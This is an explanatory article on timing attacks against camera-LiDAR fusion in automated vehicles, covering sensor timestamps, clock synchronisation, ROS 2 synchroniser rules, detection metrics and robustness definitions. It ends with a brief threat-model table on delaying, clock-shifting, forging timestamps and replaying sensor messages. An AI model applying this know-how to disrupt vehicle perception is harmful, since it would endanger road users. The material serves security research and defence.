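# Temporal misalignment between sensors as an attack on camera and LiDAR perception

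## How camera and LiDAR data are matched in time

A temporal misalignment attack deliberately changes the timing of a vehicle's sensor data, or the time labels on that data, without changing its content. It targets automated vehicles that detect other road users by combining camera images with readings from LiDAR (light detection and ranging), a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers call this sensor fusion. Fusion software assumes that the image and the LiDAR reading show the same instant. If one is a few tenths of a second older, a moving car appears in a different place in each, and the software may put the car where it used to be or miss it altogether.

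Research on the attack is recent. Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (*Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, 2025) and Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, 2025) delayed one sensor's data in recorded drives and measured how much the detection of other road users fell. Understanding these attacks requires knowing how a vehicle normally decides which image belongs with which LiDAR reading.

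### What each sensor records

A camera records light on a flat grid of pixels during a very short exposure. Software can use the edges, colour and texture in the image to tell a cyclist from a signpost, but the image contains no direct measurement of distance. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the widely used driving dataset of that name, describes locating objects in three dimensions from images alone as challenging. A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and computes the distance to whatever reflects them. Its output is a point cloud, a list of points that each have three coordinates and usually a reflectivity value. A point cloud locates objects very accurately, but its points are sparse and have no colour, and *nuScenes* gives the typical range as 50 to 150 m. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) describes the scanner used for KITTI, an older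 dataset recorded on the streets around Karlsruhe. The scanner has 64 laser beams and a distance accuracy of 2 cm, and it records about 120,000 points per scan.

Cameras and LiDARs record at different rates. According to Shahriar and colleagues, cameras on automated vehicles typically take 30 to 60 images a second, and LiDARs produce 10 to 20 scans a second. A new image therefore appears every 17 to 33 ms and a new scan every 50 to 100 ms, so many images have no scan from the same moment.

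A spinning LiDAR measures each direction only when its beams point that way, so a full scan at 10 Hz takes 100 ms. Two objects on either side of the angle where the rotation begins lie next to each other in the finished point cloud, although the scanner measured them almost 100 ms apart. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m in that time. The capture time of a measurement is the physical moment when the sensor recorded the scene. An image has approximately one capture time, but a scan has a range of them, so any single time assigned to a scan is a convention.

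Datasets timestamp LiDAR scans differently. KITTI gives three timestamps for each scan: the start of the rotation, the end, and the moment when the scanner faced forward. In nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues timestamp each scan at the end of its rotation and each image at the start of its exposure. Their scanner turns 20 times a second, so if the beams pass a camera halfway through the rotation, the camera's image has a timestamp 25 ms earlier than the scan's, even though both sensors captured that part of the street at the same time. Studies of timing attacks mostly give each scan one capture time and ignore how long the rotation takes. That is reasonable for delays of 100 ms or more, but less so for very small ones.

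Dataset builders prevent most of this misalignment with hardware. In KITTI, an electrical contact at the base of the rotating scanner triggers the cameras whenever the scanner faces forward. In nuScenes, each camera exposes when the beams cross the centre of its view. *Velocity Driven Vision* (2024) describes how the front left camera goes first and the others follow in a fixed order, so even the six images of one set are not quite simultaneous. In nuPlan, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) presents, each camera has its own offset for the same purpose. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats such triggering as standard practice in earlier driving datasets. Triggering cannot give every scan an image when the cameras run slower than the scanner. The nuScenes cameras run at 12 Hz and the scanner at 20 Hz, so some scans have no image.

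### From capture to fusion

Triggers control only when the sensors capture data. The image and the scan then travel separately to the computer that fuses them.

A small computer attached to the camera, called an electronic control unit (ECU), packs each image into a message and writes its own clock reading into the message's header as a timestamp. The LiDAR's ECU does the same for each scan. The fusion computer later uses the timestamp as the capture time, but the two are close only if the ECU writes the timestamp promptly. In the laboratory network of Shahriar and colleagues, each sensor computer reads its clock when it publishes the message, so any processing before that point makes the timestamp slightly late. Finkenzeller and colleagues also list varying delays before timestamping among the ordinary causes of poor alignment.

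Both messages then enter the vehicle's Ethernet network. A KITTI scan takes up about 1.9 MB, so a single scanner running at 10 Hz produces about 19 MB every second. Ethernet splits messages into packets that share cables and switches with other traffic, so the transit time varies from one message to the next. Many vehicles use a software layer called middleware to handle the exchange. A common choice is ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is built on it. Sensor programs publish messages under a topic name, and any program that subscribes to the topic receives them. The Data Distribution Service (DDS) carries the messages between computers. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) explains that in DDS's asynchronous mode, a sensor program passes its message to DDS and continues without waiting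 for delivery.

The fusion computer keeps a buffer for each stream, which is a short queue of the most recent messages. Messages may not arrive in the order they were captured. An image may arrive before a scan that the LiDAR captured earlier, or after one that it captured later. The timestamps are meant to correct for this. A program called the synchroniser pairs one message from each buffer and passes the pair to the fusion model, whose detections go to the software that plans the vehicle's path.

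Timestamps from two computers can be compared only if their clocks agree. Ordinary computer clocks drift apart, and clock synchronisation corrects them over the network. In the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), one clock is selected as the grandmaster, and all the others continually adjust to it. Automotive Ethernet uses a version called gPTP (generalized PTP, standardised as IEEE 802.1AS). Shahriar and colleagues note that vehicle makers often need clocks to agree to better than a microsecond, and attribute this requirement to AUTOSAR, a car-industry software standard. Robots have often used less precise synchronisation. *Time Synchronization in modular collaborative robots* (2018) describes the older Network Time Protocol as the common tool in ROS systems, and adds that synchronising the system clocks is sometimes impossible and sometimes too inaccurate.

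The protocol ensures only that two synchronised ECUs reading their clocks at the same moment get the same time. The sensors still capture data at different moments, and their messages still take varying amounts of time to arrive. The protocol also does not verify that an ECU recorded the time its clock showed. It gives every timestamp in the vehicle a common source, which makes that source an attractive target for an attacker.

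### The synchroniser's rule

With sensors that run at different rates, timestamps almost never coincide. ROS 2 has a policy called ExactTime that accepts only identical timestamps, and for a free-running camera and LiDAR it would produce next to nothing. The usual choice is therefore approximate-time synchronisation, which Shahriar and colleagues formalise as follows. Write *t*<sub>C</sub>(*i*) for the timestamp of camera message *i* and *t*<sub>L</sub>(*k*) for the timestamp of LiDAR message *k*. For each camera message still without a partner, the synchroniser searches the LiDAR buffer for the message *j* with the nearest timestamp:

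*j* = the *k* for which |*t*<sub>C</sub>(*i*) − *t*<sub>L</sub>(*k*)| is smallest.

It accepts the pair if

|*t*<sub>C</sub>(*i*) − *t*<sub>L</sub>(*j*)| ≤ *τ*,

and removes both messages from their buffers. The number *τ* is the tolerance window, the largest timestamp difference at which the synchroniser still accepts a pair. ROS programmers call it the slop. The same rule works in the other direction for LiDAR messages that lack an image.

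Suppose there is no interference, both sensors run at 10 Hz, the LiDAR is slightly behind the camera, and the tolerance window is 50 ms. The camera's four images have timestamps of 0, 100, 200 and 300 ms. The LiDAR's first three scans have timestamps of 12, 109 and 214 ms. The network then loses a scan, and the fourth to arrive has a timestamp of 412 ms.

| Image | Timestamp | Nearest unused scan | Timestamp | Difference | Result |
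|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 ms | L1 | 12 ms | 12 ms | pair |
| C2 | 100 ms | L2 | 109 ms | 9 ms | pair |
| C3 | 200 ms | L3 | 214 ms | 14 ms | pair |
| C4 | 300 ms | L4 | 412 ms | 112 ms | no pair |

Image C4 has no match, and L4 is held for the next image, due at 400 ms. If L2 had spent an extra 60 ms in a busy switch, the pairs would be the same, because a delay in transit does not change the timestamp. C2 would have been held until L2 arrived. A window of 120 ms would have paired C4 with a scan from 112 ms later, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.6 m in that time.

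The synchroniser subtracts the timestamps in the message headers and ignores the content of the messages. If somebody swapped the point clouds of L1 and L3 but left their headers alone, every entry in the table would stay the same. A false timestamp can therefore cause the synchroniser to match a camera image with the wrong point cloud.

Engineers choose the width of the window case by case, as a compromise. *The Matter of Time* (2021) shows that the box drawn around an object in the image overlaps the box from the point cloud only while the trigger times of the camera and LiDAR differ by less than the tolerance. Published settings vary widely. The fusion system in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) allows 100 ms and keeps queues of 100 messages. Shahriar and colleagues also use 100 ms in their laboratory network, which is as long as a 10 Hz scanner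 takes to complete a full rotation. *M-LIO* (2022), a system that estimates a vehicle's motion from several LiDARs, matches scans within 10 ms.

Real synchronisers are more elaborate than the rule above. The documentation of ROS's *message_filters::sync::ApproximateTime* describes a search for the set of messages with the smallest spread of timestamps, in which no message appears twice and no two sets cross. A limit on the spread is optional and off by default. The search can also add delay, because the program may have to wait for the next message to confirm that the current candidate is the best. For messages spaced 100 ms apart, that delay can be about 100 ms. Like the simple rule, the search uses only timestamps, and the documentation gives this as the reason why it is safe for messages that were delayed arbitrarily on the way. A newer class in ROS's *message_filters* package can use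 arrival times instead, but the documentation advises against it because those delays are unpredictable. The advice is sound where the timestamps can be trusted, but following it discards the only time reading that the fusion computer makes itself.

LatestTime, a policy recently added to ROS 2, stores the newest message from each sensor and releases a full set whenever any sensor delivers a new message. This gives frequent output, but the *Survey of Real-Time Support* points out that the policy does not limit the time difference between messages in a set.

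### Four ways to combine the data

Once a pair has passed the synchroniser, the fusion model assumes that its camera and LiDAR data were captured at the same moment. Finkenzeller and colleagues classify fusion models by the stage at which they combine the two kinds of data, and they tested one model of each type.

Early fusion, used in VirConv-L, combines the raw data. The model can use everything the sensors recorded, but this requires heavy computation, and images and point clouds must first be converted into compatible form. Deep fusion, used in EPNet, first runs each sensor's data through its own network to extract intermediate features (numerical summaries of patterns such as edges or surfaces), then combines those features. In late fusion, used in CLOCs, each sensor's branch produces finished object proposals, which the model then reconciles. The proposals are compact, but any information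 a branch missed in its own input is lost before they are combined.

Multi-stage fusion processes camera and LiDAR data in sequence. In Frustum ConvNet, an image detector first finds objects, and each detection defines a region of space. The model then examines only the LiDAR points inside that region, which saves a great deal of computation. The image and LiDAR data must be closely matched in time, because a region drawn from an old image may contain none of the points that belong to a moving car.

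The boundaries between types of fusion are loose, as Finkenzeller and colleagues say. Shahriar and colleagues tested three models. BEVFusion combines both sensors' data in a shared view from above, and MMF-JDT detects objects and tracks them over time. They label the third model, MVXNet, early fusion. However, it joins LiDAR data to features that a network has already extracted from the image, which is closer to deep fusion by the definitions above. Claims that one type of fusion resists delay better than another therefore depend partly on how researchers label the models.

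All these models were trained on camera images and LiDAR scans that were matched in time. Finkenzeller and colleagues observe that the algorithms are built for simultaneous input and have no way to handle anything else, so the components that supply their data must do all the alignment.

### Datasets and scores

Most of the evidence on timing attacks comes from KITTI and nuScenes. Geiger and colleagues recorded KITTI in the autumn of 2011 from a station wagon with four cameras and a LiDAR scanner that rotated ten times a second. Each rotation triggered the cameras once, so images and scans come in matching pairs at 10 Hz. KITTI's *Object Tracking Evaluation 2012* lists 21 training and 29 test sequences. Annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around the objects in the point clouds, and the sequences that Shahriar and colleagues used have these boxes for every frame. KITTI's separate object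 detection set consists of scattered frames and cannot be used to test delay because the preceding frames are missing. Finkenzeller and colleagues instead assembled four continuous drives from KITTI's raw recordings, at 5 Hz.

nuScenes is larger and denser: 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with six cameras, one LiDAR and five radars. Annotators labelled 23 classes of object, but only in keyframes, which occur twice a second. The scans and images in between are available without original labels. One "frame" of delay can thus mean 100 ms in KITTI, or 200 ms in the drives of Finkenzeller and colleagues. In nuScenes it is 50 ms if one counts scans, about 83 ms if one counts images and 500 ms if one counts keyframes. A figure for "one frame of delay" says little until one knows which of these it refers to.

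Researchers express the harm from a delay as a fall in some score. The basic measure for a single detection is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the volume they cover together:

IoU = *V*<sub>intersection</sub> / *V*<sub>union</sub>.

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Finkenzeller and colleagues count a detection as correct above 0.5. The thresholds in the benchmark of the robotaxi company Waymo, given on its page *3d detection*, are 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. If a predicted box has exactly the right size for a car 4 m long but lies a distance *d* too far back, the IoU is (4 − *d*)/(4 + *d*), which drops below 0.7 at 0.7 m and below 0.5 at 1.33 m. A car that moves at 50 km/h relative to the sensor covers 1.39 m in 100 ms, the duration of one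 KITTI frame. A delay of one frame can therefore make a correct detection count as wrong even though the model has found the car.

Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, *tp*/(*tp* + *fp*), where *tp* is the number of true positives and *fp* is the number of false positives, or detections with no matching object. Recall is the share of real objects that the model found, *tp*/(*tp* + *fn*), where *fn* is the number of objects it missed. A detector assigns a confidence to every box, and if only the most confident boxes are kept, precision tends to rise as recall falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every level of confidence. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area over all object classes, though Shahriar and colleagues also use the term for a single class, as in "car mAP".

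nuScenes computes its mAP differently. A detection there counts as correct if the centre of the predicted box lies close enough to the true centre on the ground, and the score is the mean over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m as well as over ten classes. Caesar and colleagues chose this because a pedestrian's box is so small that a slight error of position can bring the IoU to zero. The box that lies 1.39 m too far back fails the two tighter limits and passes the two looser ones, where an IoU threshold would have rejected it outright. A given delay can therefore cost a model less on nuScenes than on KITTI for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

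Tracking adds identity. A tracker gives each object a number and should keep it from frame to frame; when it gives a known object a new number, or swaps the numbers of two objects, researchers record an identity switch. Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) combines the errors, summed over all frames:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / (true objects).

With 100 true objects, 10 misses, 5 false alarms and 2 switches, MOTA is 0.83. It can fall below zero because the number of false alarms has no limit. Switches are usually few compared with the other errors, so MOTA reflects detection more than identity. Luiten, Os̆ep and colleagues (2020) argue in *HOTA* that earlier tracking scores overemphasised either detection or the linking of detections over time, and they propose a score that balances the two. KITTI adopted HOTA as its main tracking measure in 2021, according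 to KITTI's *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)*.

### What the design takes for granted

The images and scans in a dataset are already paired, but a vehicle on the road has to pair them itself many times a second. Shahriar and colleagues identify three assumptions that this pairing depends on.

One assumption of the design is that gPTP keeps the same time on every ECU and that no device on the network can set those clocks wrong. If the LiDAR's clock in the example above were 60 ms ahead, scan L1 would have a timestamp of 72 ms, and the synchroniser would pair it with C2 instead of C1.

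An ECU with a perfect clock can still write a false timestamp into the header. The fusion computer has no other record of when the sensor captured the scene, so it relies on the timestamp the sender provides.

The design also assumes that the middleware delivers each message from the real sensor, unaltered and soon after capture, and that nobody stores old messages and republishes them. ROS 2 does not enforce authentication or encryption by default, so in a standard installation these assumptions depend on keeping unauthorised users off the network. The tolerance window does not check whether messages are recent, because the synchroniser compares the two timestamps with each other, not with the current time.

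## What counts as misalignment, and how it differs from old data

A LiDAR scan can reach the fusion computer late, carry a false timestamp, or both. These faults cause different damage and need different checks, but the literature often uses one word for all of them. Shahriar and colleagues define them separately.

### The timing quantities

Let *u*<sub>C</sub> and *u*<sub>L</sub> be the capture times of an image and a scan. Let *t*<sub>C</sub> and *t*<sub>L</sub> be their timestamps, and *u*<sub>F</sub> the moment when the computer fuses the two. Then:

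- clock offset = |*t*<sub>C</sub> − *u*<sub>C</sub>| for the image and |*t*<sub>L</sub> − *u*<sub>L</sub>| for the scan
- reported misalignment = |*t*<sub>C</sub> − *t*<sub>L</sub>|
- true misalignment = |*u*<sub>C</sub> − *u*<sub>L</sub>|
- staleness = |*u*<sub>F</sub> − *u*<sub>C</sub>| for the image and |*u*<sub>F</sub> − *u*<sub>L</sub>| for the scan

The fusion computer can calculate only the reported misalignment, because everything else depends on capture times, which it does not know. The name "clock offset" is slightly misleading, because it covers any error in a timestamp, including one that an ECU with a perfect clock writes on purpose. In an example from Shahriar and colleagues, a scan carries the timestamp 183 ms instead of 163 ms. This 20 ms clock offset causes the synchroniser to match the scan with the wrong image.

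Papers use different terms for these problems. Shahriar and colleagues call misalignment "semantic relative temporal misalignment" and staleness "semantic absolute temporal misalignment". *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses "sensor staleness" for data that arrives from different sensors with varying delays, which is closer to misalignment than to staleness as defined here.

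Two relations follow from the definitions. The fusion time cancels when one staleness is subtracted from the other, so the true misalignment is the difference between the ages of the image and the scan. Two equally old measurements are perfectly aligned. The other relation is an upper limit:

true misalignment ≤ reported misalignment + clock offset of the image + clock offset of the scan.

The tolerance window limits only the difference between the two sensors' timestamps. If the window is 100 ms and a LiDAR scan's timestamp is wrong by 500 ms, the synchroniser can accept an image and scan captured 600 ms apart. But if both sensor clocks are 60 ms fast, the errors cancel and the pairing stays correct.

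### Four cases with numbers

Suppose the computer fuses an image and a scan at 200 ms, with the usual short network delay taken as zero. A car is approaching at 10 m/s relative to the sensors. It was 21 m away at 100 ms and is 20 m away at 200 ms. All times in the table are in milliseconds.

| Case | Image: capture time / timestamp | Scan: capture time / timestamp | Reported misalignment | True misalignment | Staleness of image / scan |
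|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 200 / 200 | 200 / 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Scan late, honest timestamp | 200 / 200 | 100 / 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Scan late, false timestamp | 200 / 200 | 100 / 200 | 0 | 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Both late, honest timestamps | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 / 100 |

When a scan arrives late with a correct timestamp, the outcome depends on the synchroniser. If the image with the same timestamp is still in the buffer, the synchroniser matches the two, and the pair is aligned but 100 ms old, as in the last row. If that image has gone, the synchroniser can only pair the scan with a newer one. A 50 ms window rules out that pair, and the vehicle may have no fused result for that moment. A 100 ms window allows it, and the model receives an image with the car at 20 m and a point cloud with the car at 21 m. A delay with correct timestamps therefore tends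 to produce old data or missing pairs. It produces misalignment if the window is wide and the matching image has gone, or if the software simply takes the newest message from each sensor. Finkenzeller and colleagues' threat model includes a system without timestamps, where any network delay directly changes which data the model combines.

A false timestamp gives the fusion computer no sign of misalignment. Both headers and the computer's own clock read 200 ms, exactly as they do when both sensors are on time. An attacker can falsify the timestamp by changing the sensor's clock, the header or the message stream.

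When both streams are equally late, the image and the scan both show the car 21 m away. The model can draw a box that fits this data well but is 1 m from the car's current position. A check that compares the two sensors finds nothing wrong. Comparing the timestamps with the current time would reveal the 100 ms delay, if the timestamps are correct.

This difference affects how to interpret the experiments by Shahriar and colleagues, who set each sensor's delay separately, in frames. If they delay only the LiDAR by one frame, the scan is both one frame old and one frame out of step with the image, so a fall in the score could come from either. For MVXNet on KITTI, adding a camera delay to a LiDAR delay made almost no difference to the score, even though equal delays remove the misalignment. This suggests that most of the damage to that model came from the age of the scan and little from its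 misalignment with the image.

### How much delay a detection survives

The loss from a late scan can be estimated with geometry. Take a true box of length *L*, width *W* and height *H*, and a predicted box of the same size and orientation that lies a distance *s* too far back along its length, with *s* smaller than *L*. The boxes share a volume of (*L* − *s*)*WH*. Together they cover twice the volume of one box minus the shared part, which is (*L* + *s*)*WH*. Width and height cancel:

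IoU = (*L* − *s*) / (*L* + *s*).

A detection counts as correct while its IoU is at least the threshold *q*. Solving for *s* gives the largest shift it can survive:

*s*<sub>max</sub> = *L*(1 − *q*) / (1 + *q*).

An object moving at speed *v* relative to the sensors covers this distance in *s*<sub>max</sub>/*v*. For a car 4 m long, the distance is 0.7 m at a threshold of 0.7 and 1.33 m at a threshold of 0.5. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, the car covers these distances in about 70 ms and 133 ms.

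These limits are generous in one respect, since they assume a box that would be perfect without the delay. A box that is already 0.32 m too far back has an IoU of 0.85 and can move only another 0.38 m, which takes 38 ms at 10 m/s. (If the original error lies in the other direction, a small delay actually improves the score.)

The limit also depends on the direction of the shift. If the vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a car that stands across the road, the late box is displaced along the car's width. For a width of 1.8 m, the limit at a threshold of 0.7 is 0.32 m, or 32 ms. At the same speed, a pedestrian's box that is 0.8 m deep falls below a threshold of 0.5 after a shift of 0.27 m, or 27 ms. A shift at 10 m/s passes the four distance limits of nuScenes after 50, 100, 200 and 400 ms.

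When a box fails the threshold, the software still detects the car but places it somewhat out of position. An error of 0.7 m in the distance to a car 40 m ahead will rarely change how the vehicle brakes, but the same error sideways may put the car in the wrong lane. The scores do not distinguish between these outcomes.

The calculation also assumes that the model takes an object's position from the LiDAR. This seems to hold for MVXNet. In one scene, Shahriar and colleagues delayed the LiDAR by five frames, and the predicted boxes moved towards the objects' past positions. Some objects also disappeared from the predictions, which a simple shift does not explain.

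### Why parked cars shift too

A sensor measures positions relative to itself, so the speed in the formula is always the relative speed. If the vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a parked car, a scan that is 100 ms old shows the car 1 m too far away, as it would if the car were approaching a stationary vehicle. For a vehicle at 50 km/h, the 0.7 m limit allows about 51 ms for a parked car and 25 ms for an oncoming car also travelling at 50 km/h. A car ahead travelling at the same speed as the vehicle does not shift, however late the scan is.

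Turning adds a sideways shift that grows with distance. A vehicle taking a bend of 20 m radius at 30 km/h rotates about 2.4 degrees in 100 ms. In that time, a stationary object 20 m away moves sideways by 0.8 m in the sensor's view.

One of the four drives that Finkenzeller and colleagues tested shows the effect. Their test car takes a long left turn at about 30 km/h past parked cars, and no other vehicle moves. In 200 ms it covers 1.67 m, while a 4 m box can shift by at most 1.33 m along its length and still meet their IoU threshold of 0.5. When the LiDAR data was 200 ms late, CLOCs' recall fell from 0.98 to 0.01, and recall for EPNet and Frustum ConvNet fell to 0.02 and 0.03. The fourth model, VirConv-L, fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, so the shift in box position cannot fully explain the results.

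Software can correct for the vehicle's own movement by shifting old measurements to where they would lie now, a step called ego-motion compensation. The size of the shift depends on how old the measurements are, so a scan with a false timestamp gets the wrong correction or none.

According to *The Syncline Model* (Jellum, Bryne and colleagues, 2022), noise in sensor fusion depends only on the sensors, while the error from poor synchronisation depends on the vehicle's motion and the size of the timing error. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, a timing error of 2 ms shifts an object by 2 cm, as much as the KITTI scanner's own distance error. Even without an attacker, when vehicles share LiDAR data, differences in when their sensors capture scans can misplace moving objects by more than a metre, according to *StreamLTS*.

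### Three definitions of robustness

*Sync or Sink?* (Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues, 2024) proposes three general standards for a fusion system that tolerates timing errors, which the calculation for a single box does not provide. Each compares the system's output on misaligned data with its output on aligned data.

Let *f*(*t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>n</sub>) be the output when the sensors record the scene at times *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>n</sub>, and let *D* be the difference between two outputs, such as the distance in metres between two boxes for the same car. Let *ε* be the largest acceptable difference and *Δ* the largest timing error under consideration.

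Reference-point-based robustness starts from an ideal moment *t*\*, at which all sensors should have recorded the scene. The system is robust if

*D*(*f*(*t*\*, …, *t*\*), *f*(*t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>n</sub>)) ≤ *ε*

whenever each of the times lies within *Δ* of *t*\*. Since one sensor can be early and another late, two measurements may be up to 2*Δ* apart.

The sample-point-based definitions consider every moment between the earliest and latest actual recording times, rather than a fixed ideal moment. Strong robustness requires the output to be within *ε* of the aligned output for all of these moments, while weak robustness requires this for at least one of them. In the general form of both definitions, the requirement must hold for every set of recording times that spans at most *Δ*.

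In the example of the approaching car, the scan is from 100 ms, the image is from 200 ms and the acceptable error is 0.5 m. If the model ignores the image and puts the car where the scan shows it, at 21 m, the result meets the weak definition because it exactly matches the aligned output for 100 ms. It fails the strong definition because the aligned output for 200 ms is 20 m, which makes the error 1 m. A box at 20.5 m would meet both definitions. If the ideal moment is 200 ms, the box at 21 m also fails the reference-point-based definition.

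Weak robustness therefore doesn't rule out old data. It guarantees only that the output describes some recent moment, so a planner that assumes it describes the present can still be wrong by a metre. For a moving vehicle, the reference-point-based definition with the present as the ideal moment is more useful.

Kuhse and colleagues used KITTI to test a three-dimensional object detection method that fuses one image with one LiDAR scan. They found it moderately robust to misaligned images but particularly sensitive to misaligned LiDAR data. One possible reason is that a car straight ahead that moves from 21 m to 20 m grows by only 5 percent in the image, so a box from an old image still fits it well, while an old scan places it a metre off. A late image should matter more for a car crossing the view, because the car moves much more in the image. Finkenzeller and colleagues, who based their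 model of timing errors on the reference-point definition, point out that the 2024 study did not examine how movement in a scene affects the result.

### Alignment sets

Two years later the group found a fault in its own definitions, which all assume that perfectly aligned data comes from a single moment. Some fusion systems use data from several moments by design. In *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026) consider a system with a 10 Hz camera and a 5 Hz LiDAR. To avoid wasting images, the system matches the boxes from two consecutive images, averages them, and combines the average with one scan.

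The images are 100 ms apart. The best single reference moment is halfway between them, 50 ms from each, so under the old definition a correctly working system has 50 ms of misalignment. If each image can also be 1 ms early or late, the figure rises to 51 ms, of which only 1 ms is a fault.

An alignment set replaces the single moment with a list of constraints, each of which gives the intended time of one measurement. That time can be fixed, or it can depend on the times of other measurements. In general form, the misalignment of a measurement *s* is

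*t*<sub>s</sub> − Σ *w*<sub>r</sub>*t*<sub>r</sub> − *θ*,

where the *t*<sub>r</sub> are the times of the measurements it refers to, the *w*<sub>r</sub> are their weights, and *θ* is the intended offset. To require a scan halfway between two images, one gives each image a weight of one half and sets the offset to zero. The experiments use the largest absolute value in the list as the misalignment of the whole set. Kuhse and colleagues prove that the definitions of 2024 are special cases.

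An engineer can write the set in two ways for the example with two images and one scan. An anchored set gives each measurement a fixed time: the first image at *t*\*, the second at *t*\* + 100 ms and the scan at *t*\* + 50 ms. A relative set requires only that the second image follow the first by 100 ms and that the scan lie halfway between them. If all three measurements are 100 ms late, the anchored set gives a misalignment of 100 ms and the relative set gives zero. Which set to use depends on whether old but mutually consistent data counts as a fault.

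### What the 2026 experiments found

Kuhse and colleagues tested the idea on a pipeline based on Autoware. One network detects objects as two-dimensional boxes in the images, and another detects them as three-dimensional boxes in the point cloud. The pipeline projects the three-dimensional boxes into the image and keeps only those that overlap a camera detection. Each fusion takes about 56 ms on a fast graphics card, so a car at 10 m/s moves about another half metre before the result is ready. The staleness defined above does not include this time.

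The data came from 155 KITTI drives, with 77,500 combinations per setting, each of two images and a scan. KITTI has no scans halfway between consecutive images, so the experiment used images 200 ms apart, and its timing errors were multiples of 100 ms. Kuhse and colleagues compared each result with the pipeline's own output on aligned data, so the figures measure how much misalignment changed the output, and a perfect score does not mean the pipeline found every real object. They report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the distance between matching detections.

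When every measurement was within 100 ms of a single reference time, the mean position error was 0.27 m, the largest error was 3.5 m and the mean F1 score was 0.83. With a 600 ms limit, the mean error was 0.40 m, the largest was 5.6 m and the F1 score was 0.65. The sixfold increase in the limit raised the mean error by only about half, partly because the experiment drew timing errors at random up to the limit, so many were smaller. Another reason is probably that position error can be measured only for detections with a counterpart in the aligned output, so a car that disappears lowers the F1 score but isn't counted in the mean error.

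The next table shows how the estimate for a given fault depends on the definition. For each definition, Kuhse and colleagues calculated the largest misalignment the fault could produce, then looked up the average error measured at that level. In both alignment sets, the scan is meant to lie halfway between the images.

| Fault | Definition | Misalignment | Mean F1 | Mean position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
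| None | single reference moment | 100 ms | 0.831 | 0.27 m |
| None | anchored set | 0 ms | 1 | 0 m |
| None | relative set | 0 ms | 1 | 0 m |
| Each measurement up to 100 ms early or late | single reference moment | 200 ms | 0.764 | 0.36 m |
| Each measurement up to 100 ms early or late | anchored set | 100 ms | 0.823 | 0.25 m |
| Each measurement up to 100 ms early or late | relative set | 200 ms | 0.785 | 0.35 m |
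| All measurements shifted by 100 ms | single reference moment | 200 ms | 0.764 | 0.36 m |
| All measurements shifted by 100 ms | anchored set | 100 ms | 0.823 | 0.25 m |
| All measurements shifted by 100 ms | relative set | 0 ms | 1 | 0 m |

The perfect scores are true by definition, since they come from comparing an output with itself. The useful result is that, for random errors of up to 100 ms, the single reference moment overestimates the position error by about 40 percent compared with the anchored set. The relative set also does worse than the anchored set here, because it measures one error against another. If the first image is 100 ms early and the second 100 ms late, the gap between them is wrong by 200 ms. A set written for the wrong design also fails. For example, one that places the scan at the time of the second image assigns a 100 ms error to the faultless system.

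A further test used the longest KITTI drive, about eight and a half minutes. The researchers interpolated the images and LiDAR boxes to get 5 ms time steps, so the data is partly synthetic. They made each measurement up to 25 ms early or late. In some runs, they also shifted all later measurements by another 10 ms every 30 seconds, for a total of about 170 ms by the end of the drive. This accumulated shift affects both sensors equally, so it makes the data older or newer without misaligning the sensors with each other.

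The shift raised the mean position error from 0.12 m to 0.67 m and lowered the F1 score from 0.83 to 0.66 when measured against the anchored set. Against the relative set, the error stayed at 0.41 m and the F1 score at 0.77. An engineer who used only the relative set would conclude that nothing had happened, although by the end a car with a relative speed of 10 m/s could be nearly two metres from its reported position.

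Kuhse and colleagues also measured how well each definition of misalignment correlates with the error of individual fusions. Without the growing shift, the relative set had the highest correlation, 0.39 (1 is a perfect linear relation), and the single reference moment reached at most 0.04. A correlation of 0.39 means that misalignment accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in error. A weak relation is plausible because 25 ms of misalignment makes a large difference for an oncoming car and almost none for one that keeps pace with the vehicle.

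All of these measures assume the recording times are known. Researchers working with a recorded dataset know them because they introduce the delays themselves. Software in a vehicle would have to rely on timestamps, so if a late scan had a false timestamp, even a well-designed alignment set would give a misalignment of zero.

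## How an attacker can change the timing of sensor data

An attacker can disrupt the timing of a LiDAR scan in four ways: delay the scan on its way to the fusion computer, shift the clock that the sensor's computer reads, write a false timestamp into the header, or resend an old scan as if it were new. These methods come from two published threat models. Finkenzeller and colleagues consider attackers who can delay messages or disturb clocks but cannot alter messages. Shahriar and colleagues, whose attack is called DejaVu, consider attackers who can disturb the clock, forge timestamps or impersonate a sensor.

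| Route | Access needed | What reaches the synchroniser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding messages back | A point on the network path, or enough traffic to congest it | Late messages with correct timestamps | Staleness, and misalignment up to the tolerance window |
| Shifting the shared clock | A part in the network's clock synchronisation, or a point on its path | Timestamps from clocks that disagree | Misalignment, often with staleness |
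| Writing false timestamps | Control of the sensor's ECU or of the middleware | Fresh data with wrong timestamps | Misalignment, with either the image or the scan stale |
| Replaying old messages | Membership of the ROS 2 network | Old data with current timestamps, mixed with the real stream | Misalignment and staleness |

### Holding messages back

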